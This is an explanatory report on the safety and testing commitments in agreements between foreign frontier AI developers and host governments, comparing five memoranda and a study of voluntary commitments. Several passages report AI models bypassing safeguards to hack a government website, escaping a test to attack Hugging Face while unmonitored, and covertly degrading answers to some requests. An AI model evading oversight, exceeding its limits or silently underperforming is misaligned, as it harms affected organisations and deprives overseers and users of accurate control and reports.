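# Safety by design and joint evaluation when foreign AI developers work with national governments: what the commitments require and who checks them

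## Foreign AI developers, host governments and the bodies that test models

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call these companies *frontier developers*. Since 2023 they have signed agreements with a growing number of governments, their own and foreign ones, in which the signatories typically promise safe deployment and cooperation on testing. A *host country* is one where people use a foreign developer's model, or whose government has signed an agreement with that developer. A developer's *home government* is the government of the country where it is based, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

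Many of the promises rest on *safety by design*, the principle that a maker looks for risks and reduces them while building a product, instead of waiting for someone to get hurt. Car makers have to work this way, and a regulator checks them. US government researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the measurements and set national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026, points out that AI models are handled very differently, and that American developers have agreed to testing voluntarily. A foreign government starts from an even weaker position.

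### Why a host country depends on the developer

Strictly speaking, a *model* is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers that the developer produces by training on huge amounts of data with specialised chips. For most host countries, this training happens abroad. The host government does not see the training data and has no part in deciding what the model will refuse to do. Using the model usually involves sending data across a border too. A request typed in Canberra may go to a data centre in another country, where the developer or its cloud partner runs the model and sends back the answer.

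The developer can also retrain the model, loosen a filter or retire an old release, normally without asking the host country. Evaluators refer to a *model version*, meaning one specific state of a model, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. A ministry that tested a chatbot in March may be using something different in June under the same product name.

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI (2025) offers to help partner states build data centres and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. Local data centres may well determine where a country's data is stored, but they give its government less control over the model than one might expect. OpenAI makes the offer "in coordination with the US government", and none of the terms it announced gives the partner government a say over when the model changes.

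A developer's home government can also intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A few months later Britain was affected, though it has one of the stronger *AI safety institutes* (government bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever their official names). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over, according to press reports. The British institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that his testers were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's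 Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list every model. He added that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A model can affect a country that has not deployed it. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, Agence France-Presse reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times). An agreement that covers only what the developer sells in Australia would not cover such an incident.

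### The model, the deployed system and three kinds of test

People use a model as part of a *deployed system*, which also includes the operator's instructions, the data the model can look up, the tools it can use (such as a browser or a payments database), the filters around it, and its users. The same model can be used in a school tutoring app and a benefits office, and the two systems can fail in quite different ways. *Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and add others to the system by putting filters around the model and monitoring accounts for abuse.

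A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Much confusion about the agreements comes from treating these different kinds of test as the same.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do serious harm or help someone do it, for instance by finding a way into a computer network or explaining how to make a nerve agent. Evaluators often prefer to run these tests with the safeguards off, because they learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. In tests of safeguards, the evaluator leaves them on and tries to get past them.

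DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of October 2026, shows the difference between measuring a model's capability and measuring its safeguards. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built it with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on its 600 questions, which cover chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale's own results. On capability, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67%. On safeguards, the models still answered most of the questions they had themselves marked as potentially dual-use. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so an answer is not always a failure. The more worrying result is that the models' readiness to answer did not match the balance of risk and benefit.

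A host country still needs to test whether a system will do its job where it will be used, with the local language, the local law and the records that local staff actually keep. Governments have begun working on such tests. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists joint exercises on how AI works across different languages, and others on whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) leak data or become involved in fraud. The methods are still new, and Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

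A *joint evaluation* is a test to which a developer and a government body both contribute access, methods or staff. Timing matters because *pre-deployment access* lets an outside evaluator examine a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix or delay it.

### Memoranda, contracts and statutes

Most agreements between developers and governments, and between one institute and another, are *memoranda of understanding*, or MOUs: signed statements of shared intent, usually without legal force. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an MOU on AI safety. In the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the partners "intend to" do nearly everything listed, including developing a shared approach to evaluations, exploring staff exchanges, and sharing information as far as national laws and contracts allow. The only countable item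 is "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", and neither government could have sued the other if that exercise had not taken place.

An MOU has some value because it names contact points, gives officials a reason to get in touch, and makes a flat refusal publicly embarrassing. Governments keep signing them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) records that the two countries' institutes signed one in July 2026. The wording has not become much firmer. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments are still "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations".

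A contract, by contrast, commits each party to something definite, and a court can order payment or performance if one of them fails to deliver. A government that buys an AI service can write testing rights, notice of model changes or a right to terminate into the purchase. But a contract binds only those who signed it, and only to its written terms. Testing bodies use several kinds of agreement at once. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists both a formal research and development agreement between its testing centre and OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum of understanding with the federal agency that handles procurement.

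A statute binds even companies that have signed no commitments, and a legislature can back it with penalties and inspection powers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute and sets transparency, safety and accountability duties for high-risk and generative AI, according to the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, a database entry under the institute's Korean name. The British institute, by contrast, gets access to models before release because developers have agreed to provide it.

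To determine whether a document is binding, lawyers look at its wording and at what the parties intended, since the title alone does not settle the question. A document titled "memorandum" occasionally contains a binding clause, so the text is a better guide to the parties' obligations than the announcement.

### How governments came to test models

Before 2023, hardly any government employed people who could examine a frontier model. That changed in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that month. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would assess severe risks and at what point they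 would judge a risk intolerable. Governments there also announced an international network of AI safety institutes. More countries then set up bodies of their own.

Since then, Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain replaced it with "security" in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role stayed more or less the same. The American body changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the order.

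| Country | Present name | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
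| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

(From June 2025 until autumn 2026 the American centre also went by CAISI, so the abbreviation in a document of that period may mean either the American or the Canadian body.)

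Despite their similar names, these bodies do quite different jobs. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A host country that relies on CAISSI's findings is therefore relying on a body charged with resisting some of the rules the country might want to write. The Associated Press found that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office.

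The British institute has the widest experience of testing unreleased models, and in October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million. It moved to the Cabinet Office when Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the science department it had belonged to. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* covers this change. Japan's institute has concentrated on guidance for evaluators and coordination among ministries, while Singapore's has concentrated on research into testing methods, including multilingual tests. The Korean institute, backed by the AI Basic Act, carries out evaluations and research.

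Three bodies share the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The ministry leads, the National Research Council runs government-directed projects, and CIFAR, a research organization, funds outside scientists. This arrangement dates from the institute's launch, which Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. Canada's new AI strategy is to provide a further C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

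Australia's institute is the youngest of the seven, and it shows that an institute's name can imply much more *local evaluation capacity* than the institute has. This capacity is the staff, computing power, access rights and legal powers a host country has for testing AI systems itself. In July 2026 the assistant minister responsible called the institute "a national testing capability", as quoted in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). A ministerial briefing released under freedom of information law describes a more limited capability (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). When officials wrote it, parts of the monitoring work and the international liaison were in place, but the rest had to wait until the department bought computer systems and recruited staff. The institute also has MOUs with frontier developers, so a country can have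 signed agreements with developers while its testing body is still incomplete.

Anyone reading one of these agreements should therefore ask three questions. What did the developer promise, and is the wording definite enough to show whether the promise was broken? Who tests the model: the developer, its home government, the host country, or nobody in particular? Who can check whether the developer kept its promise? Checking requires access to the version people are using and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

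## What the signed agreements promise

Five agreements between an American developer and a foreign government show most of the variety in such agreements: Anthropic's with Australia, Britain and Japan, and OpenAI's with Britain and Singapore. Australia and Britain published theirs in full, while Japan's safety institute and Singapore's digital ministry published official summaries. The three full texts are short, and the quickest way to understand them is to look at the verbs. Outsiders can later check whether a company did what it said it "will" do, but a promise to "explore" something is kept once anyone at the company has considered it.

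### Australia and Anthropic

Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and science, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum between the government and the company on 1 April, and the government published it the same day (Australian Government, 2026). Only the second of its five parts is about safety. The others cover the economy, infrastructure and support for local industry. The main safety clause, 2.1, lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to develop a shared understanding of new AI capabilities, opportunities and risks.

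Clause 2.1 has no verb of its own and depends on clause 1.4, where the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in the ways that follow. On safety, Anthropic has therefore said only that it intends to hold exchanges. Clause 2.1 doesn't specify how many exchanges, when they will happen or which models they will cover, so one video call about a new release would arguably satisfy it. In clause 2.2, Anthropic says it will explore opportunities to expand in Australia and to work with local research institutions in areas including AI safety.

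The firmest wording is in clause 3.3, under which Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for companies that build data centres. An official could compare a data centre with those expectations and find a mismatch, but nobody could check compliance with clause 2.1 this way. Clause 1.3 commits Anthropic to upholding Australia's laws and values, though it already had to obey the laws. Under clause 5.3, the parties will look for opportunities to work with the public service, and one example given is ensuring that Anthropic's models "reflect democratic values".

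At the end of the memorandum, the parties state that they do not intend it to have legal effect. It gives Anthropic no advantage in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and it leaves the government free to deal with other companies. These disclaimers also protect Australia, because a minister who signs does not limit what a future regulator can do. The parties can also make "separate arrangements" on particular subjects, so a more detailed testing agreement could already exist or follow later.

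Anthropic described the deal in stronger terms than the memorandum does. It announced that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the Australian institute and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations", but the words "evaluation" and "test" do not appear in the memorandum. Anthropic also compared the deal to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where, it said, early access had helped governments form an independent view of the technology. The Australian text mentions access only in clause 5.2, which concerns local companies' and researchers' access to Anthropic's infrastructure.

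If the joint tests never happen, Australia will be able to point to Anthropic's web page but to nothing in the document that its minister signed. Read charitably, the page describes a kind of collaboration that Anthropic may have already discussed with officials in Canberra, and quite possibly both sides do expect to test models together. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* also presents joint safety evaluations as part of the partnership, and a reader would reasonably think that Australia had secured them in writing.

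### Britain's two memoranda

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The Anthropic agreement has the firmer wording on safety. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through the British institute to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. Anthropic would plainly be going back on this commitment if it broke off the collaboration.

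The memorandum contains nothing on how early the institute sees a new model, whether Anthropic switches off the safeguards for the institute, or what the institute may publish. Any written terms on these points would be elsewhere. Both British memoranda are "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The phrase is standard, but it allows for other documents that the public has not seen.

Most of the Anthropic memorandum is about using AI to improve public services. In one sentence, the government promises that it "will prioritize" privacy and public trust as it develops and introduces AI tools. Anthropic makes no matching promise about how its model, Claude, will behave in those services. The two sides aim "to advance best practices" for responsible deployment in the public sector. In its announcement, Anthropic made the stronger claim that the collaboration would "establish" them.

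The OpenAI text works differently. Section 4 of the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with a firm sentence, in which the two sides "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and security risks and to reduce the risks. Everything specific comes afterwards, in a list of things that the collaboration "may include":

- expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the British institute, with a new programme for sharing technical information
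- spreading knowledge of model capabilities and risks across government
- exploring joint safety research
- developing safeguards that protect the public

The word "may" makes these activities optional, so OpenAI could do none of them and still keep to the text, provided it collaborated in some other way. The passage on safe deployment, in section 2, is even weaker. There the partnership "may also include exploring" how the public sector can use AI in line with British safety standards, so even the exploring is optional.

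OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this, telling readers that the memorandum contained "non-binding commitments to explore". Its announcement also changed the list. Joint "safety research" became "security research", the item on sharing knowledge across government covered capabilities but no longer risks, and the item on safeguards was missing. These changes may just be careless abbreviation (Britain had renamed its own institute from "safety" to "security" five months earlier). Still, OpenAI announced less than it had signed in London, while Anthropic announced more than it had signed in Canberra, so anyone who compared only the two announcements would probably conclude that Australia had secured better testing terms than Britain.

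The phrase "safety by design" appears in none of these three texts. The closest match is the OpenAI memorandum's item on developing safeguards together, which could mean building them in before anyone is harmed. However, that item is only on the memorandum's "may include" list.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's agreement is narrower than the others and, perhaps for that reason, clearer. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and published a summary in Japanese and English. According to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two will exchange information and best practices on the methods companies use to evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of their own models.

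The Japanese and English versions of the summary differ slightly. In the Japanese version, the partners support work on internationally applicable common standards, while in the English version they support the exploration of internationally applicable "tools and benchmarks". The difference could matter later because a standard can set a level that a model has to reach, whereas a benchmark only measures the model's performance.

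Anthropic described the agreement much as the institute did, as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. In a later remark about Australia, it named Japan among the countries where early access had helped governments. This is puzzling because neither public account of the Japanese agreement mentions early access, though the full memorandum may contain more.

Singapore's agreement with OpenAI is hardly about safety. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) sets out three areas of work: a laboratory where OpenAI's engineers will help local organisations use its models, training for teachers and technology workers, and wider access to AI tools for citizens and small businesses. OpenAI commits more than S$300 million and plans more than 200 technical jobs. These are the most concrete figures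 in any of the five agreements, but neither the ministry nor OpenAI (2026) gives a date by which the money must be spent, and the ministry expects the jobs "in the next few years".

Neither the ministry nor OpenAI mentioned evaluations or Singapore's AI safety institute. The laboratory is to work on public services, finance and healthcare, where a faulty system can do a lot of damage, and the institute specialises in the multilingual testing that such systems need. Singapore may still handle testing through other channels, and a country is free to sign a purely commercial agreement.

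### The five agreements compared

| | Australia–Anthropic | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | Japan–Anthropic | Singapore–OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | February 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Signatories | Industry and science minister; Anthropic's chief executive | Technology secretary; Anthropic's chief executive | Technology secretary; OpenAI's chief executive | Japan AI Safety Institute; Anthropic | Digital ministry; OpenAI |
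| Verb of obligation on safety | "intend to cooperate" | "will continue" | "will collaborate"; specifics "may include" | agree to exchange information | none in the press release |
| Model access promised to evaluators | none | none | none | none in the summary | none in the press release |
| Tests named | none | none | none | none in the summary | none in the press release |
| Duty to publish results | none | none | none | none in the summary | none in the press release |
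| Duty to report incidents | none | none | none | none in the summary | none in the press release |
| Remedy if a party does not deliver | none; no legal effect | none; not legally binding | none; not legally binding | none in the summary | none in the press release |
| What the government published | full text | full text | full text | official summary | press release |

A model may still be tested where the entry is "none". The British and American institutes jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, as Anthropic noted when it opened its Tokyo office. The company signed its memorandum with Britain three months later, and the memorandum contains no terms that require testing to continue. A government without an established testing relationship would not gain one by copying the British text.

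### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge comes closer to the language of safety by design. One of its ten principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, published the principles on 4 December 2026 at a reception in Buckingham Palace. King Charles had invited technology executives and others to Dumfries House, his Scottish base, in September to begin the work.

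ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten principles in Spanish. Under the principle on design, AI must not rely on manipulation or deception. Another principle describes prudence at the frontier as common sense and requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Individuals, companies and states must answer for the power they hold. People must keep responsibility for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or freedom. Other principles concern work, education, and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The drafters did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. As reported, the principle on testing leaves open who does the testing, what counts as rigorous, and what should happen to a model that does badly.

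It is also unclear who has agreed to what. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. According to Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, the document is voluntary and has no list of signatories. LBC reports in *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* that the companies "have agreed" on the principles. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, presents them as values drawn up with the companies, which would be a much weaker commitment than signing them. If Faisal is right, a company accused of ignoring the principles could reply that it never signed them.

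Each memorandum names two parties, but they have promised each other very little. The Dumfries House text contains a stronger requirement, that developers rigorously test dangerous capabilities, but perhaps nobody in particular has committed to doing so.

### Are non-binding promises empty?

The obvious objection is that, without a penalty, a company can sign and then do nothing, do half of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot verify. The signing ceremony still leaves the public thinking that somebody has taken care of the problem. A government may also be slower to pass a law if it believes it already has an agreement.

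Supporters of such agreements can point to their speed. The Dumfries House Principles took about three months from the first meeting to publication. South Korea's AI Basic Act took more than a year just to go from the final vote to entry into force, and a memorandum between two willing parties can probably be quicker than either. Non-binding texts also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, and let governments with very different legal systems ask for the same thing.

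Supporters add that an agreement helps a company and a government work together, and some evidence supports this. After the British memorandum, Anthropic and the technology department built an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, to guide people through official procedures. Anthropic calls it one of the first major outcomes of their work since the signing. But the company used this cooperation to bring a product into government, so a host country that wants tests should not assume that an agreement will also lead to them.

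The best evidence on both arguments comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far the 16 companies had fulfilled these commitments by the end of 2024.

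The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the commitments themselves. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had met it. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, so two careful readers with the same documents could not always tell whether a company had kept its word.

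| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average was 53%, which is hard to square with the view that such promises are simply empty. The details are less comforting. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the one for red-teaming that covered every type of risk named in the commitment. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right. There were three indicators, and with 11 companies at zero and none at full marks,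 the average cannot be higher than about 21%.)

For host countries, the most relevant indicator is whether a company shares non-public information with government. Again only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, both by signing memoranda that gave the American institute direct access to their models. This is probably the study's best argument for memoranda. All 16 companies belonged to a large government-run consortium, but membership did not count because the researchers found no evidence that confidential information passed through it. However, the two companies earned the point for having a channel, and the researchers did not establish how much information went through it. Unlike the American memoranda, the Australian and British texts do not provide for access to models.

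A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the companies had promised to publish their work under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Earning a point also does not prove good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are also two years old, and frontier developers have changed a great deal since then.

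A harder problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain such a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories were already working in ways that matched the promises. If so, a high score partly reflects which companies chose to sign. They also describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven companies about their progress after one year. The six that replied had done a fair amount of red-teaming and watermarking but had made less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them more reliably than those that would have let outsiders examine their work.

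Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to the particular company, and open to public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing on what the company has done. The memoranda are tailored, since each concerns a single developer, but they are less precise than the White House commitments. A yes-or-no indicator based on clause 2.1 of the Australian memorandum would be something like "has held a technical exchange with the Australian institute", which a single meeting would satisfy. A joint evaluation would make a much better indicator, because it concerns a particular model and either takes place or does not. Anthropic announced joint evaluations, but the parties left them out of the text. None of the three full texts requires a progress report.

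LaCasse reports that the large American developers made new voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2026, and that its AI task force agreed deadlines with them in December. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether an evaluation partnership exists by the deadline, but it is not known what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses it.

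## What "safety by design" requires of a national deployment

"Safety by design" has no settled meaning in AI yet, and without one a company cannot break a promise to provide it. The idea is much older than AI. In 1965 the American campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car makers, and not just careless drivers, for deaths on the road. A year later Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars. Telling people to drive carefully does little to protect them from a steering column that can impale them in a crash, and only the manufacturer can redesign it.

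### From seatbelts to software

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has applied this idea to online services since 2018. Its *Safety by Design* sets out three principles: companies should not leave safety to their users, should give users control over their own safety, and should be open about how well their protections work. It lists 18 steps under these principles, such as making a named person or team accountable for user safety, writing a risk assessment, and publishing yearly figures on abuse. Another step is for companies to check, before they release a feature, that they have reduced its risks for all users, "particularly for those with distinct characteristics and capabilities". This step suits AI rather well, but others make more sense for a social network than for a model.

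The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, concedes in a video that "Principles themselves do not lead to tangible change", and her office has built self-assessment tools to help companies act on them. eSafety offers its practical guidance partly to help companies prepare for regulation, so a company that ignores the guidance has not necessarily broken a law. The principle underpinned Australia's minimum age law for social media (Howell, 2026), but the rule a platform can break under that law is the one about age.

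The American version of safety by design is about cybersecurity. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two other American agencies and the cyber authorities of six other countries published CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which urged software makers to build security in from the start. CISA wants makers to take responsibility for whether their customers stay secure. It also says products should include protections such as multi-factor authentication at no extra cost, which anyone can check by reading a company's price list. Over 200 manufacturers have signed a voluntary pledge to take "specific, measurable actions".

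AI has nothing so concrete. The three published memoranda never mention safety by design, and neither does the security paper that OpenAI wrote for partner countries in May 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, says that the company builds "for safety at every step". The closest thing to a design requirement is in the principles for national security work that OpenAI published in July 2026: "Oversight must be part of the partnership and system design." Those principles cover only national security and law enforcement, so a school or a hospital cannot rely on them. None of these texts makes safety by design a specific obligation.

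### Six layers of a deployment

Someone has to turn "safety by design" into requirements, and a national deployment has six layers where they can apply: the model's training; the filters and account monitoring around the model; the particular system's instructions, data and tools; the security of weights and data; the people who take over when the system fails; and the monitoring used to decide when to withdraw it. Host officials can generally see the least of the layers closest to the model.

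Training covers rules of conduct as well as refusals, and OpenAI publishes its rules as the *Model Spec*. OpenAI says in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that the red lines in those rules, such as not enabling mass surveillance, apply to every deployment, including those in partner countries. Evidence of this would be test results for the exact version the host country uses. A ministry there could produce some of these results itself by running the prompts OpenAI has published, which the company used to check models against the rules, and could run them again after each update. But the ministry could not find out whether OpenAI had trained the model on those prompts.

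Some of the promises about conduct also have a narrower scope than the red lines. OpenAI promises that users will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and that adapting a product to a country will not change the balance of facts, but both promises apply only to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The written promises do not cover an app that a health ministry builds on the same model.

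The next layer is filters and account monitoring. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) described a plan with four parts: controls on who gets access, *classifiers* (smaller models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), a slower second check, and a procedure for responding to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around safeguards). Good evidence would include how often the filters miss a dangerous request, how often they block a harmless one, and how well they held up against outside attackers, but a host government normally sees only the answers that come back.

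A developer can lower the quality of a model's answers to a class of requests in a way that a user cannot detect from a single reply. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a technical document that its Fable 5 model would recognise requests about building frontier language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly so that foreign adversaries could not use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, and a clinic or a tax office would probably never encounter them.

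The host has a much better view of the deployment's instructions, data and tools, at least when its own staff or a local contractor write the instructions and grant the permissions. It can then check the text of the instructions, the list of permissions, and a log of everything the system did with its tools. Safety by design works best here because some limits hold however badly the model behaves. For example, an assistant without permission to change a patient's record cannot corrupt it. When the developer builds the local version, it needs to tell the host what it has changed. OpenAI, which has been piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia, promises that when it leaves something out of an answer for legal reasons, the answer will indicate what kind of information is missing and why. Students could see such a label, but they could not tell when an answer that needed one lacked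 it.

Security is harder to inspect. In its security paper for partner countries, OpenAI promises hardware protections, encryption and continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models, and says that no person or organisation gets access without its direct approval. Checking these promises would require access logs and reports from testers hired to attack the system. A host may have the servers in its own country and still have no right to examine what runs on them, because the controls that prevent theft also block inspectors. A local data centre also creates risks for the developer, because more people work close to the model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The host can more easily check what happens to its citizens' data, provided that it keeps its own record of what it sends abroad.

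Human fallback is mostly the host's job, although a developer can help by designing a system that hands over to a person cleanly. OpenAI warns in its national security principles that human reviewers may simply defer to the system or lack the time to assess its output. A drill is the best evidence that the fallback works, and the host can watch it. A fallback also protects against losing the model altogether. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, during the American export restrictions of June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. A foreign office that had built a service on either model would have needed another way to serve people that day.

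Finally, someone has to watch the system in use and be able to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most internal and external deployments, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI tightened these arrangements after its models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, and new monitoring for its most capable training runs requires about 20% more computing power.

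A host government sees the developer's monitoring alerts only if the developer shares them. The developer monitors for misuse and model misbehavior, so it would probably miss an assistant that misstates a local rule on maternity pay. To catch such errors, the host government needs its own logs and a way for people to complain. It also needs its own way to turn the assistant off.

### Who decides what is safe enough

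OpenAI's security paper makes one firm commitment on testing: "Each deployment of new models will undergo risk evaluation prior to deployment." This wording is stronger than anything about testing in the Australian or British memoranda. But the paper doesn't specify who carries out the evaluation, which tests it includes, whether the host learns the result, or what happens if a model does badly. The preceding sentence says that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", which suggests that OpenAI may decide a country is too risky a place for a model. OpenAI repeatedly promises in the paper to work with the US government, including export control officials, but gives the host government no part in the evaluation.

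No later paper has openly replaced the security paper. OpenAI's programme page, which lists updates up to February 2026, still links to it and to later papers on general principles and localisation. The bigger changes have been to the *Preparedness Framework*, which the security paper relies on to define risk.

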